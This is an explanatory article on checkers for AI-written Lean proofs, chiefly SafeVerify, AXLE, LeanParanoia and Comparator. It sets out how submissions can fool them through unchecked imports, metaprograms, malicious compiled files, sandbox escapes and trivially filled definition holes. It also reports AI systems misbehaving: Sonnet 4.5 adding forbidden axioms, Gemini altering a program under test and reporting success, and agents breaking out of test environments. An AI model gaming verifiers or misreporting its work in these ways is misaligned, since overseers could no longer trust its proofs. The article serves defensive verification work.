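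| `target` declared as an axiom | Kind mismatch |
| A proof that uses a lemma with `sorry` in it | Disallowed axioms |
| No stored theorem, although Lean printed no error | Declaration not found |

The last row is the fault behind DeepSeek's invalid proofs, which lean4checker had missed.

A setter can easily overlook how blank definitions weaken the comparison. Suppose the trusted copy leaves a function `f` blank and fully defines another function `g` that calls `f`. Then `g` also depends on `sorry`, so SafeVerify does not compare the body of `g`, and a theorem about `g` no longer has a fixed meaning. The fix suggested on Reservoir's page is to make `g` take a function as an argument, which removes its dependence on `f`.

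The ban on `partial` and `unsafe` matters mainly in coding tasks. The later version has a `--disallow-partial` flag to enable the ban on partial definitions, though the page's list of checks still describes that ban as automatic. The ban can't guarantee a usable program. Rute noted that Lean's `Nat.find` can turn a proof that a suitable number exists into a function that tries 0, 1, 2 and so on until it finds one. GasStationManager answered that such a function at least runs, and that its speed is a separate problem.

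SafeVerify soon had users outside the Arena. TheoremMarketplace, which pays bounties for theorems through smart contracts, uses it to check proofs, and PutnamBench has used it for some entries on its leaderboard. SafeVerify also has separate branches for older Lean versions, so people can recheck published proofs from DeepSeek, Kimina-Prover, Seed Prover and Trinity with the version each was written for.

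### Files that the submission imports

Rute asked Carneiro whether he could break SafeVerify. On 12 May Carneiro replied that it looked pretty good but trusted imports. The program replays the declarations in the submitted file and accepts everything the file imports without checking it.

Suppose a submission consists of `Main.lean`, which contains `target`, and `Helpers.lean`, which contains a lemma that the proof uses. SafeVerify replays `Main` but loads `Helpers` without checking it. It would therefore accept `target` even if a metaprogram had stored the lemma in `Helpers` without sending it through the kernel. The axiom check follows references into imported files, so it would find an ordinary `sorry` there, but it would miss an unchecked lemma that depends on no axioms.

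SafeVerify's comparison of statements has a similar limit because it covers only the declarations in the trusted copy's own file. It confirms that the trusted and submitted statements both mention `LT.lt`, but it does not check that both files imported the same definition under that name.

How much this matters depends on the import whitelist. At the Arena, the server saved each submission as a single file in a fixed Lean installation, so it could import only from libraries the site had chosen. GasStationManager had relied on this restriction. A grader can't rely on it if it accepts several files or lets the submitter supply compiled modules. Such a grader could reject every import outside Mathlib, but that would block legitimate projects that keep their lemmas in separate files as well as the example above.

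By September 2025, verifying such projects had become a practical problem. The AI system Gauss had produced a Lean proof of a strong form of the prime number theorem, and Rute (2025), in *Checking large AI generated projects*, asked how anyone should verify a development of that size. He suggested running both lean4checker, to recheck the proofs in every file, and SafeVerify, to check the axioms and the final statement.

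GasStationManager wondered whether this required lean4checker's `--fresh` mode, which replays every constant, including those of imported libraries, into one new environment. That can take much longer because it uses a single thread. Carneiro explained that the ordinary mode is enough, because a module that passes is correct if its imports are. So if Mathlib is correct and `Helpers` passes, `Helpers` is correct, and if `Main` then passes, it is correct too. The checks can run in parallel, as long as they cover every module down to libraries that someone has already checked.

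lean4checker does not repair the comparison of statements, because it has no trusted copy. Rute's full procedure therefore begins with the statement:

1. Trace the main theorem and every definition that its statement needs.
2. Put only these into a template project, with `sorry` for each proof.
3. Have a person inspect the template.
4. Run lean4checker on the whole finished project.
5. Run SafeVerify, or a similar tool, to compare each template file with its final version.

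For the prime number theorem, the first three steps were manageable because the statement used only one definition from outside Mathlib. Rute was less sure how far to trust Mathlib's own definitions. He mentioned the Liquid Tensor Experiment, an earlier formalization project, which had added small theorems as tests to establish what its definitions meant.

The procedure still relies on the grader to supply the libraries. If a submitter can replace the stored copy of Mathlib, a check that assumes Mathlib is correct proves nothing. Carneiro also warned that a grader must avoid running untrusted initialization code when it loads a file's imports. Neither tool's result is very reliable if the submission has already tampered with the machine, and SafeVerify's documentation recommends compiling in a sandbox for this reason. Reservoir's *Deprecated* notes that lean4checker uses Lean's own kernel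 rather than an independent one. The page has that title because Lean has included the tool as `leanchecker` since version 4.28.0, making the separate version obsolete.

### When the same text gives a different term

A comparison of terms can also reject a correct proof of the right theorem. Wieser gave the clearest example in November 2025, in *Track checking function in Pantograph*, a thread that Aniva (2025) opened about a similar checker. The theorem `foo` states that no pair of natural numbers (x, y) satisfies x · y < 0. The submission contains exactly the same statement but defines the same set of pairs above it, under the name `bar`.

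Lean turns the pattern (x, y) into a small auxiliary function named after the declaration that first needs it, and reuses that function if the same one is needed later in the file. The statement therefore contains `foo._match_1` in the trusted copy and `bar._match_1` in the submission. Pantograph rejected the submission even though the two functions do the same thing. Henrik Böving, who was building Comparator at the Lean FRO, confirmed that SafeVerify and Comparator would reject it too.

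Imports can have the same effect. In the October discussion that Rute had started about the FRO's plans, Joseph Myers noted that Lean may find an instance by a different route when the imports differ. In one file it might find multiplication on a number system directly, and in another it might extract the multiplication from a proof that the system is a ring. The operation is the same either way, but the stored terms differ.

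Böving advised rejecting such cases rather than handling them cleverly, because each special rule gives an attacker something to exploit. As a workaround, he suggested in December keeping the statement as a definition in a separate file that nobody edits, so that the submission's other definitions can't affect how Lean names the parts of the statement. Carneiro had proposed much the same arrangement in May, for other reasons.

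It is hard to say how often this happens. Some figures from December 2025 come from Patel (2025), in *Tool to verify a solution solves the actual problem?*, who ran coding agents on problems from several Lean benchmarks and counted how many solutions compiled without `sorry` and how many of those passed SafeVerify:

| Agent and model | Compiled | Passed SafeVerify |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with Opus 4.5 | 234 | 203 |
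| Codex with GPT-5.1-Codex | 92 | 90 |
| Claude Code with Sonnet 4.5 | 45 | 39 |

Altogether, SafeVerify rejected 39 of 371 solutions, or about one in ten. Patel attributed most of the failures to `native_decide`, and said that Sonnet 4.5 occasionally introduced axioms even though he had told it not to. So these figures mostly measure how often solutions broke SafeVerify's rules about assumptions, and provide little evidence about mismatched terms.

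Some of the rejections were still harsh. One solution used `native_decide` only to show that the greatest common divisor of 90 and 92 is 2, which has many ordinary proofs. Another used it to settle an entire Putnam problem about pairs of subsets of {1, …, 10} by counting them all, which Patel called egregious because a contestant couldn't do that. SafeVerify rejects both. Its documentation points to a separate tool that replaces uses of `native_decide` with explicit proofs, so that the rest of the solution can go through the normal check.

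### Syntactic and definitional equality

SafeVerify tests for syntactic equality, meaning that two terms must have the same structure, with the same constants in the same places. The names of bound variables don't matter, so a submission may rename `n` to `m` throughout the statement.

Definitional equality is more generous. It counts two terms as equal if the kernel can turn them into the same term by computation, for example by unfolding definitions or evaluating functions. The kernel already treats a proof of one such statement as a proof of the other. For the conclusion of `target`, the two tests give these results:

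| Conclusion in the submission | Syntactically equal to `4 < n * n`? | Definitionally equal? |
|---|---|---|
| `4 < n * n` | Yes | Yes |
| `n * n > 4` | No | Yes, because `>` unfolds to `<` with the sides exchanged |
| `2 + 2 < n * n` | No | Yes, because 2 + 2 computes to 4 |
| `4 < n ^ 2` | No | No |
| `2 < n` | No | No |

In the fourth row, both tests reject a submission that a mathematician would accept as a solution, because the equality of n² and n · n is a theorem that needs a proof in Lean. Lean computes `n ^ 2` as (1 · n) · n and multiplies by recursion on the second factor, so 1 · n does not reduce to n as long as n is a variable.

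Checking for definitional equality still catches changed meanings. For example, if a local instance makes `*` mean addition, `n * n` unfolds to n + n, which is not definitionally equal to n · n.

Böving thought the two versions of the `foo` example were at best provably equal, while Wieser said that enough unfolding would make them the same. Aniva then got Pantograph to accept the example by unfolding every definition that was not in both files. Since definitional equality allows unfolding, Wieser seems to have been right about this case.

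The stricter test is faster, needs less code, and doesn't require the checker to bring definitions from two environments together. Myers mentioned another advantage for problems that ask for a number. If the trusted copy contains the answer 4, syntactic equality accepts only the numeral, whereas definitional equality also accepts an expression that computes to 4. When Myers asked which test Comparator used, Böving said it was syntactic. That is a reasonable choice for judging final results, because an author can usually fix a false rejection with the separate definition file. In training, no author is there to fix it, so the model loses the reward for a correct proof.

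### AXLE: a fast check for large volumes

Checking also has to be fast during training. In the October discussion, Jannis Limperg explained that the graphics processors sit idle while a checker works through each batch of proofs, so every second of checking costs money. He asked for a checker that would trust a given copy of Mathlib and keep it loaded between proofs.

Axiom's Lean Engine, or AXLE, is a later service of this kind. Its `verify_proof` function takes a formal statement, a candidate proof and the name of a prepared environment with a particular Lean version. Axiom's *verify_proof* describes checks much like those of SafeVerify. The candidate must contain each declaration in the formal statement with the same kind and type, and a definition must have the same value unless the setter left it blank. By default, the candidate may use only the three standard axioms. It may not contain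 unsafe functions, unfinished proofs or the command `open private`, which gives access to names that a library keeps private.

AXLE compares types by definitional equality by default. It does not unfold blank definitions during the comparison, because otherwise the formal statement would reduce to one about `sorry` and never match the candidate. A caller can choose to compare types as written instead, which is faster. Axiom described that setting as "occasionally flaky" in earlier documentation and now warns that it may very rarely reject valid proofs. Axiom publishes no figures, but the wording suggests that mismatches like Wieser's are uncommon in ordinary use.

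By default, AXLE ignores the candidate's import lines and substitutes the standard header of the chosen environment, so it can reuse a copy already in memory. Axiom (2026) made this the default in July. Before that, mismatched imports caused an error. The substitution acts as a very strict import whitelist, so a candidate can't bring in an unchecked file. A caller can turn it off, but AXLE then processes the imports as written, which is much slower.

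Several other settings can make the check less strict. The caller can name theorems that are allowed to contain `sorry`, and AXLE then ignores errors and forbidden axioms inside them, though it still checks their statements. The caller can also allow axioms from native computation by name pattern, which Axiom advises against for untrusted code. The problem setter must control these settings. Another option tests whether the candidate disproves the statement. If the problem leaves an answer to be filled in, the candidate must then show that no answer works, since refuting a single answer would not refute the problem.

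AXLE saves time partly by relying on the environment that Lean built while running the candidate's code. Axiom says that a creative adversary could use metaprogramming to make an invalid proof appear valid, and that it doesn't expect to fix this. For untrusted code, Axiom recommends slower checkers that run proofs in isolation. SafeVerify's replay guards against part of this risk, so AXLE is weaker here, though it handles imports more safely by default.

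This trade-off is awkward in a training loop, because unreviewed AI proofs are exactly what a fast checker has to process in bulk. Rute still thought a fast tool was necessary, but wanted the slow one for final benchmark results and anything that involves money. His suggestion from May also applies here. A developer could run AXLE on every attempt, run a stronger checker on a sample of the proofs AXLE accepts, and treat any disagreement as a sign that the model has found a gap in AXLE.

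### LeanParanoia: checking without a trusted copy

All these tools require a correct statement written beforehand. Often none exists, for instance when an AI system announces a theorem it chose itself. Oliver Dressler's LeanParanoia is for such cases. Given the name of a theorem, it examines that theorem and everything the proof depends on.

According to its Reservoir page, LeanParanoia replays declarations with lean4checker and looks for `sorry`, forbidden axioms, unsafe or partial functions, native computation, and the attributes `extern`, `implemented_by` and `csimp`. Users can switch off individual checks or name libraries, such as Mathlib, for the tool to trust and skip.

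LeanParanoia can't establish that the theorem is the right one. A submission that proves `2 < n` under the name `target` passes if its proof is sound, because the tool has no record of what `target` should state. To limit changes of meaning, it searches the source for phrases such as "local instance" and "local notation". This search has the same weaknesses as other text filters, although the user can allow a phrase that an honest proof needs. The project's page warns that the tool can't guarantee complete soundness, and recommends a checker with a trusted copy for critical proofs.

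In a December 2025 thread in the Zulip Chat Archive, Rute made a similar assessment of LeanParanoia, another checker that works without a trusted copy. He liked that it didn't assume an independent, trusted statement would be available, because he thought that assumption was often unrealistic. But he found its checks ad hoc, and expected them to accept some fake proofs and reject legitimate work. LeanParanoia seems most useful for warnings during development, and Dressler intended it as a tool that AI agents could call while they work.

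A trusted copy can sometimes be made afterwards. Böving warned against generating one automatically from the submission, since an error or trick in the submitted statement could then end up in the trusted file. Rute suggested that if the theorem is easy enough to state, a person can write the statement without relying on the submission, then use the submitted theorem to prove it. If that proof succeeds, a checker such as SafeVerify can compare the result with the new statement in the usual way.

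## Comparator: separate builds, exported proofs and full rechecking (October 2025 to January 2026)

SafeVerify loads the compiled files it checks, and AXLE relies on an environment that the submission's code helped to build. The Lean FRO's checker, Comparator, avoids both but is slower. Its developer, Henrik Böving, described it in October 2025 in the thread where Rute had asked about the FRO's plans. Comparator is designed for a correct trusted copy and a submission that may be "arbitrarily evil". According to the tool's README, *Comparator*, the FRO received feedback from the team behind AIMO, a competition series that needed a reliable way to judge AI-written Lean on the Kaggle platform.

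### Setting up a check

A Comparator project keeps the trusted copy in `Challenge.lean` and the submission in `Solution.lean`. For the running example, `Challenge.lean` states `target` and ends in `sorry`, while `Solution.lean` repeats the statement and proves it with `nlinarith`. A short configuration file tells Comparator what to check:

```
{
  "challenge_module": "Challenge",
  "solution_module": "Solution",
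  "theorem_names": ["target"],
  "permitted_axioms": ["propext", "Quot.sound", "Classical.choice"],
  "enable_nanoda": true
}
```

The setter can name several theorems and choose the permitted axioms, which SafeVerify fixes at the standard three. If a problem assumes an unproved conjecture, the setter can therefore add it to the permitted axioms. The last line turns on the second kernel, nanoda. The README's sample file leaves it off, and the October 2025 version had no such setting.

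### From source files to a verdict

Comparator then works through six steps:

1. It builds the trusted copy in a sandbox.
2. It runs a separate program, lean4export, on the compiled trusted copy. This program writes the declarations out as plain data, also in a sandbox.
3. It builds and exports the submission in the same way.
4. It compares the statement of each listed theorem in the two exports, along with every declaration that the statement uses.
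5. It collects the axioms behind each submitted proof and rejects any that the configuration file doesn't permit.
6. It replays the submission's exported declarations through Lean's kernel, and has nanoda check them too if the setter has turned it on.

The sandbox comes from landrun, a Linux program that limits which files another program may use. While Lean builds the submission, the submission's code can read the whole file system but write only to `/dev`, which holds device files, and to the project's `.lake` folder, where Lean puts compiled files. During the export, `.lake` is not writable either. Because the code can read everything, a submission might copy the setter's private reference proof if it is stored on the same machine.

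Comparator exports the trusted copy before any of the submission's code runs. So if that code later altered Mathlib's compiled files in `.lake`, the changes would reach only the submission's export, where the comparison or the kernel should catch them. The developers know of no need to sandbox the trusted copy's build as well, but they do it anyway because it adds little overhead.

SafeVerify checks that both statements of `target` mention `LT.lt` and `instMulNat`. Comparator also checks that these names have the same definitions in both exports. For example, it follows `instMulNat` to `Nat.mul` and compares the definition of multiplication itself. A submission that changed this definition in an imported file without changing any names would fail this check.

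The proof can use lemmas that the trusted copy doesn't contain. If `Solution.lean` first proves that n is at least 3 and that n · n is at least 9, the trusted copy doesn't need either lemma. The README and Böving's account both limit the comparison to what the statement uses, and this is almost certainly how the tool behaves. However, in the security notes for lean-eval, a benchmark that runs on Comparator, leanprover, the Lean developers' organization on GitHub, claims that every constant used in the statement or the proof must be identical in the two files. If that were true, every submission to lean-eval would fail, because the benchmark's fixed `Solution.lean` proves each theorem by citing one from the solver's own file, which the trusted copy doesn't contain. The instructions in *lean eval* also tell solvers that they may add helper files.

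Step 4 has one addition, which closes a gap Joseph Myers had asked about. Lean's kernel has built-in arithmetic for natural numbers. To multiply two large numbers, it calls a fast routine instead of following the definition of `Nat.mul` step by step. This is safe only if the `Nat.mul` in the export is the usual one. Myers asked whether a submission could bring its own version of Lean's prelude, the file of basic definitions that every other file builds on. Böving answered that the comparison would catch a changed definition if the statement used it, but could miss one that the statement didn't use. He thought an attack of this kind was unlikely.

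According to the README from that month, which survives as leanprover's *Comparator* (2025), the tool compared only what the statement uses. The current version always includes the basic declarations that the kernel treats specially, so both files must import Lean's standard prelude. The same problem is much harder for a kernel that works alone. *Future work and open issues*, a page for people who write such kernels, notes that a kernel can carry its own handwritten definition of equality and compare the export with that. The full definitions of the operations on numbers are too complex for this, and the Lean community has not settled on another method. Comparator can take these definitions from the trusted copy.

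The final step runs in Comparator's own process. According to the README, this is safe because the worst outcome is a fault that makes the kernel accept a bad proof, which a separate process wouldn't prevent. The submission's code is no longer involved by then. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026) reports that a kernel fault GPT-5.6 Sol helped to find in July 2026 didn't affect Comparator, because it required malicious code in the kernel's own process.

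### Exported data instead of compiled files

A compiled module file is close to a saved piece of memory. Lean maps the file into its own memory and follows the addresses stored in it without checking them. This makes loading very fast, but a file with deliberately wrong addresses might take control of the program that loads it. Böving pointed out that if that program were the grader, the attacker might make it print that it had accepted a proof when it had not.

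An exported proof is a text file of numbered names, terms and declarations. The file contains no memory addresses. Each entry refers to others by number, so a parser can reject an entry that makes no sense.

Some program still has to load the compiled file to write the export. Comparator leaves this to lean4export, which runs as a separate process in the sandbox. A malicious file that took over lean4export could only make it send Comparator arbitrary text. The submitter would gain very little from this, because anyone can already submit any text they like, and Comparator still compares the statement, checks the axioms and runs the kernel on whatever it receives. Comparator therefore doesn't need to trust lean4export's output.

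This danger led to a real failure in January 2026, when SafeVerify, which does load compiled files, accepted a submission that was not a proof, while Comparator was unaffected.

Exports also have a practical advantage: any kernel that reads the format can check the same text. In Patel's thread about checking solutions, TongKe Xue asked whether one could simply write out the elaborated terms and run a kernel on them. The second half of Comparator does roughly this, along with a comparison against the trusted copy.

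Snir Broshi recognized Comparator's division into a trusted and an untrusted file from Metamath Zero, Mario Carneiro's proof system. In Metamath Zero, a person reads a short specification, and a small verifier checks a separate proof file against it. Carneiro designed Metamath Zero around this split, whereas Comparator adds it to Lean, which didn't have it. Comparator's trusted file is ordinary Lean source, so the setter still relies on Lean's parser and elaborator to turn `4 < n * n` into the right term.

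### Imports without a whitelist

Unlike SafeVerify, Comparator rechecks imported files. It replays imported lemmas along with the theorem, so the kernel can reject a lemma that a metaprogram stored unchecked, whether the lemma comes from Mathlib, another library or the submitter's own files.

A grader that uses Comparator therefore doesn't need an import whitelist to trust the imported proofs. In October 2025, the README allowed only `Solution.lean` to come from a potentially malicious party. The current version requires trust only in the build file and in what the trusted copy imports, directly or indirectly. Comparator can check a project with hundreds of lemma files unchanged, without the separate lean4checker run that Rute had recommended for the prime number theorem.

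A setter may still want a whitelist for other reasons, for instance to exclude a library that already contains the theorem.

### What the guarantee depends on

If Comparator accepts, the README promises that the listed theorems prove the same statements as in the trusted copy, use no other axioms than the permitted ones, and have passed the Lean kernel. The promise holds under six assumptions:

| Assumption | What can happen if it is false |
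|---|---|
| The setter controls or trusts the build file and everything that the trusted copy imports | The statement may not mean what the setter thinks. If someone has altered a definition in Mathlib, both exports contain the altered version and still match |
| Nobody has compiled the submission, or any other untrusted file, beforehand | Code from the earlier build may have changed `Challenge.lean`, so that Comparator looks for a different proof |
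| landrun and lean4export are present | Comparator stops with an error |
| landrun works, and the submission can't break out of it | The submission's code can change any file that the user can change, possibly including Comparator |
| Lean's kernel is correct or, with nanoda turned on, at least one of the two kernels is | A false theorem can pass |
| The person who runs Comparator does so without administrator rights | The README gives no reason, but a break-out would presumably do more damage |

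The build file matters because one of its two formats, `lakefile.lean`, is Lean code that can run before any sandbox exists. The README allows setters to download Mathlib's compiled files instead of building them, if they trust that nobody has changed the definitions in them.

The assumption about earlier builds also affects a grader that checks many submissions in a row. Each build may write to `.lake`, so a second submission checked in the same folder might run against libraries the first had altered. In the October README, the assumption covered only earlier builds of the submission itself, but in the current one it also covers other potentially adversarial files. The simplest solution is to check each submission in a fresh copy of the project.

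Landrun has caused most of the practical trouble. It has a vulnerability that is fixed in Linux 7.1, and until then the README recommends starting Comparator with a longer command that blocks Unix sockets, a channel between programs on one machine. According to the lean-eval security notes, on a version of Linux without the necessary support, landrun runs the program with no sandbox and gives no warning. Comparator's developers also supply a stand-in for landrun so that people can work on the tool on other systems. The stand-in provides no protection, and the *Lean 4 Gradescope Autograder*, a coursework grader that now runs Comparator, warns its users not to use the stand-in on untrusted submissions.

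A setter can avoid relying on landrun by building the submission on another machine. If Comparator finds a complete `.lake` folder, it doesn't build `Solution.lean` again, so none of the submission's code needs to run on the checking machine.

### Definition holes

Some problems ask for an object as well as a proof. In the README's simplest example, the trusted copy leaves a natural number called `large` blank and asks for a proof that 37 < `large`. Comparator couldn't handle this in October 2025. When Myers asked, Böving said it would reject such problems because a definition used in the statement would differ between the two files. He suggested that Comparator could take a list of definitions whose bodies it would not inspect, or that the setter could ask for a single object containing both the answer and the proof that the answer is right.

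In the current version, the setter lists these definitions under `definition_names` in the configuration file. Comparator checks that each definition's name, type, universe levels and safety level match the trusted copy. Lean uses universe levels to sort types and avoid paradoxes, and the safety level records whether a definition is exempt from some of Lean's checks. The definition must also pass the kernel and use only permitted axioms. A solver can then define `large` as 38 and prove the theorem with `decide`, a tactic that works out whether a simple statement is true.

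Comparator would accept 1,000 just as readily, which does no harm in this problem. The README gives a more worrying example, which in slightly simplified notation looks like this:

```
def answer : Prop := sorry
theorem settled : RiemannHypothesis ↔ answer := sorry
```

The setter wants to know whether the Riemann Hypothesis holds, so `answer` should be `True` or `False`. But a solver can define `answer` as the Riemann Hypothesis itself, and then only has to prove that the hypothesis is equivalent to itself, which takes one step. Comparator accepts this because `answer` has the right type and the proof is valid and uses no forbidden axiom. The README therefore says that another verifier, possibly a human one, must always look at how a solver has filled the holes.

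For a yes-or-no question, a setter could avoid the hole by writing two trusted copies, one with the hypothesis and one with its negation, and running an ordinary check on whichever proof is submitted. Myers similarly suggested that, for problems whose answer is a single number, the setter put the known answer directly into the trusted copy. This doesn't help if nobody knows the answer yet, or if the answer has many legitimate forms, as in Myers's example of Problem 4 of the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. Someone then has to judge whether a submitted description answers the question or merely restates it.

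Holes also make careless statements riskier. If a setter leaves a sorting function blank and asks only for a proof that its output is sorted, a function that always returns the empty list meets the requirement. The lean-eval security notes warn problem authors about such cases and say that Comparator cannot detect them, so the benchmark relies on people to review each problem before it is added.

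### Is 20 seconds too slow?

Rute asked how slow Comparator was and whether it rechecked all of Mathlib in a kernel. Böving confirmed that it did and said that, with Mathlib already compiled, checking a proof of an Erdős problem from that day had taken 20 seconds on one of the FRO's machines. Kevin Buzzard, who had feared the answer would be an hour, found this acceptable for a check done only once.

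Böving may have meant the parts of Mathlib that the proof uses. A log James Hanson posted in January 2026 shows Comparator exporting one named theorem and the three permitted axioms from the trusted copy, presumably with everything they depend on. This would help explain how a library of 2.5 million lines takes only 20 seconds. Leaving out the rest wouldn't weaken the result, since a declaration the proof never uses can't make the proof wrong.

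Böving himself thought 20 seconds was far too slow for AI training, and guessed that a checker there would need to take a second or less. Rute had assumed the 20 seconds used all 16 of the machine's cores and was relieved to hear that it used only one. Böving didn't see why that mattered, but it means that a machine with 16 cores and enough memory could check 16 proofs at once, or nearly one per second. Checking in parallel doesn't shorten the wait for any single proof, which was what Jannis Limperg had complained about on behalf of people who train models. Rute added that only proofs that compile need the slow check. If one attempt in 20 compiles, the check takes an average of one second per attempt.

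In the same thread, Böving outlined a faster version but advised against it. The exporter could write each theorem from a trusted module as an axiom, without its proof, and add its name to the list of permitted axioms. For `target`, the kernel would take Mathlib's lemmas about products and inequalities as given and check only how the submission combines them. The exporter would still have to write out definitions in full, because the kernel may have to unfold them. Lean's newer module system saves work in much the same way.

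Böving objected that this discards nearly everything that distinguishes the tool. He also said that most of the time goes into the builds and exports, the steps that provide the high assurance. Rute considered the extra risk small and the idea so natural that many people would adopt it anyway. The risk depends on who can put files among the trusted modules. If a submitter could, a false lemma would enter the proof as a permitted axiom, so a grader that works this way needs an import whitelist again.

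They also disagreed about whether a fast mode belonged in the official tool. Böving wanted "it passed Comparator" to mean one thing, without anyone having to ask which settings were used. Limperg thought clear documentation and a secure default would be enough, and that leaving the mode out would push the complexity into unofficial tools and duplicate some of the work. Niels Voss asked that any fast version at least have a different name, since a flaw in a "fast comparator" would damage trust in the official one.

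Things have gone more or less as Voss wanted. Axiom offers its own quick check, `verify_proof`, and its documentation describes Axiom Math's *comparator* as a slower, more thorough version that uses the FRO's tool. One drawback of keeping the two separate is that the slower service, according to the same documentation, supports only Lean 4.21.0 and may fail on code for other versions.

### Trusted copies written after the proof

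Comparator attracted few users at first. In late November 2025, Böving said that it worked but that the public had not yet tested it under pressure. A month later, Rute (2025) asked several people who publish AI-written proofs whether they had tried it, in *Does anyone use Comparator?* Thomas Zhu replied that his team had used neither Comparator nor SafeVerify for Seed-Prover. They looked for errors, `sorry` warnings and nonstandard axioms, and for final results they also checked that the proved statement was definitionally equal to the original. The equality check had rejected a few honest proofs, which they then inspected by hand.

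Some obstacles were mundane. Rute found landrun a nuisance because it needs Linux and the programming language Go, which nothing else in Lean's ecosystem requires. Hanson couldn't work out where to put the files until Böving posted a small, complete project. Hanson then got an error about incompatible compiled files, which only switching to an older version of Lean fixed. In response, Kim Morrison arranged for matching releases of Comparator and lean4export with each new version of Lean.

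Boris Alexeev raised a more basic difficulty with Comparator. He had worked on many AI-assisted proofs of Erdős problems, and checked them by hand or with his own script, which he called "definitely easily exploitable". He was willing to try Comparator, but one of the assumptions in its README is that nobody has compiled the submission before. Alexeev often spends a long time on parts of an unfinished proof, compiling them as he goes.

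Chris Henson didn't see the problem, since one can delete the `.lake` folder or check the proof in a fresh copy of the project. Rute agreed that authors can compile as much as they like, as long as the trusted copy is somewhere safe and the final check runs on a clean machine. He thought the attacks behind this rule were beyond the AI systems of the time and nearly all Lean users. Böving said that the rule guards against code that changes files on the disk, and that he could think of more sophisticated attacks. Rute's estimate of AI capabilities looks dated after July 2026, when AI agents broke out of their test environments, but his advice is still sound because a clean machine costs little.

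There was a more fundamental disagreement about where the trusted copy should come from. In October, Böving had warned against generating the file automatically from a submission. Rute doubted that graders could always rely on a file written in advance, since he expected many to contain mistakes and others never to be written. In December he recommended that Alexeev extract one from the finished proof and run Comparator on both. Readers would then have a thoroughly checked proof and a short file in which they could inspect the statement.

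The running example illustrates both of their points. Suppose an AI system announces `target` but proves `2 < n`. If a script copies the statement into `Challenge.lean`, both files contain `2 < n` and Comparator accepts the proof. Only a person reading the new file can catch the substitution, but they now have to read one line instead of thousands, which was Rute's point.

Suppose that the submission states `4 < n * n` but has changed `*` to mean addition. If a person copies the line as text into a clean file that imports only Mathlib, `*` has its usual meaning there, so the two statements differ and Comparator rejects the submission. If a script copies the elaborated term instead, the changed meaning is copied too and the statements match. Böving's warning therefore applies most to automatic copying of terms. Copying text by hand is reasonably safe for a statement that uses only Mathlib's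 definitions. If the submission defines new concepts for its main theorem, the trusted copy must include those definitions too, and someone has to read and understand all of them.

### Are proof assistants robust against adversaries?

Around the same time, a LessWrong post argued under the heading *Interactive theorem proving is not adversarially robust* that people place too much faith in formal proof as a check on AI systems. Its authors work on such checks themselves. They described three ways in which a proof assistant can mislead:

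- An AI system may rely on an axiom that the user didn't want, such as the axiom of choice in a proof that should yield a usable algorithm.
- The system may have a back door. ACL2, an older proof assistant, lets users switch on a trusted mode in which they can "prove" that 1 + 1 = 3, and the authors see a similar risk in Lean's metaprogramming.
- The logic or its implementation may have a fault that allows a proof of a contradiction, from which anything follows. For the proof assistant Agda, they counted 9 open and 74 closed reports with the label "false".

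A commenter replied that interactive theorem provers were still much closer to robust than other systems. The commenter thought Lean fell short because its developers had put their effort into other priorities, not because of any fundamental difficulty. The commenter conceded that arbitrary code can run during compilation and that this alone makes the whole system unsound, but knew of no holes in the kernel. Until a better safeguard existed, the commenter wrote the main theorem statements with as little AI help as possible and searched AI-written code by hand for custom elaborators. The commenter later found Comparator in the Lean manual and added a link to it.

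Comparator answers much of the complaint about back doors, because whatever a metaprogram does during the build, the resulting proof must still pass a check outside the sandbox. Configuration addresses the complaint about axioms. A setter who wants a proof without the axiom of choice can remove `Classical.choice` from the list of permitted axioms, although many proofs that use Mathlib would then fail.

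The post gives another example, about meaning, which Comparator handles only in part. The authors gave an early version of Google's Gemini a deliberately faulty sorting program and asked it to write a test. Gemini corrected the program, ran the test on the new version and reported success. If the faulty program were a Lean definition in the trusted copy, and the theorem mentioned it, Comparator would detect the substitution. If the original were in Python and someone had translated it into Lean, any translation error would be in the trusted copy, and Comparator would accept it.

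Later events have supported the post's position on contradictions. The commenter's remark about the kernel reasonably summarised what people knew in January 2026, but the kernel fault that Ramana Kumar discovered could be exploited "even when using comparator", according to The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026). Lean's developers repaired the fault in July.

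## Native code in the allowed libraries (2025 to September 2026)

Comparator rechecks the lemmas that a submission imports, but not the machine code that comes with a library. Most functions in a library have both a logical definition and compiled code, and the kernel does not prove that the two give the same answers. A disagreement does not affect an ordinary proof of `target`, but it can undermine one that uses native computation.

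### Why a function has two versions

The main reason is speed. In Lean's logic, a natural number is either zero or the successor of another natural number, and addition proceeds one successor at a time, so adding a million takes a million steps. Compiled code calls a C routine that adds binary numbers directly.

Strings show a different kind of gap between the logic and the compiled code. In the logic, a string is a wrapper around an array of bytes. According to the Lean manual, strings and byte arrays have different layouts in memory, so a conversion that looks like opening the wrapper copies all the contents.

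Sometimes the special version is for the kernel. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.34.0* (2026) reports that in September 2026 the developers redefined the Boolean operations "and", "or" and "not" in a form that the kernel evaluates much faster. The compiler doesn't support that form, so they used the `csimp` attribute to make it use the old definitions. This replacement is about as safe as possible, because the required proof of equality has to cover only four pairs of inputs for "and".

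The two versions can also differ even if nobody has replaced anything. Mario Carneiro pointed out that Lean derives the kernel's term and the compiler's code separately from an earlier form of the definition, which it doesn't store. A compiler bug alone can therefore make them disagree, and a later check of the compiled module file can't compare them with their common source.

Carneiro made this remark to Voss in May 2025, in *Trusting native_decide* (Voss, 2025). Voss also asked how confident he was that the replacements in Lean's core library were consistent with the logic. "it's definitely not", Carneiro answered. His example was input and output. The logic treats the state of the outside world as a value that a program passes along, while the compiled code acts on the real machine. He considered this a matter of design. Lean's list of axioms is inconsistent too, since it includes `sorryAx`,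 but people cope because `#print axioms` shows them which axioms a theorem uses. Lean has no such list for replaced code.

### From a computed answer to an axiom

Lean can settle some statements by calculation. One way to prove `target` is to note that n is at least 3, so that n · n is at least 3 · 3, which leaves only 4 < 3 · 3. This inequality contains no variables, and a submitter can have Lean compute it in several ways:

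- `decide` finds a program that returns `true` if the inequality holds. The elaborator evaluates it, and then the kernel does so again, from the logical definitions.
- `decide +kernel` leaves out the elaborator's evaluation. The proof is otherwise the same, as Kyle Miller explained to Moreira-Rosa (2025), in *About native_decide*, so any independent kernel can check it.
- `native_decide` compiles the program and runs it on the processor.

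`native_decide` alone couldn't prove `target`, because n can be any number. According to Lean's documentation, the function behind it takes a Boolean expression without variables, compiles and runs it, and checks that the result is `true`. It then adds an axiom that the expression equals `true`, and the proof uses this axiom.

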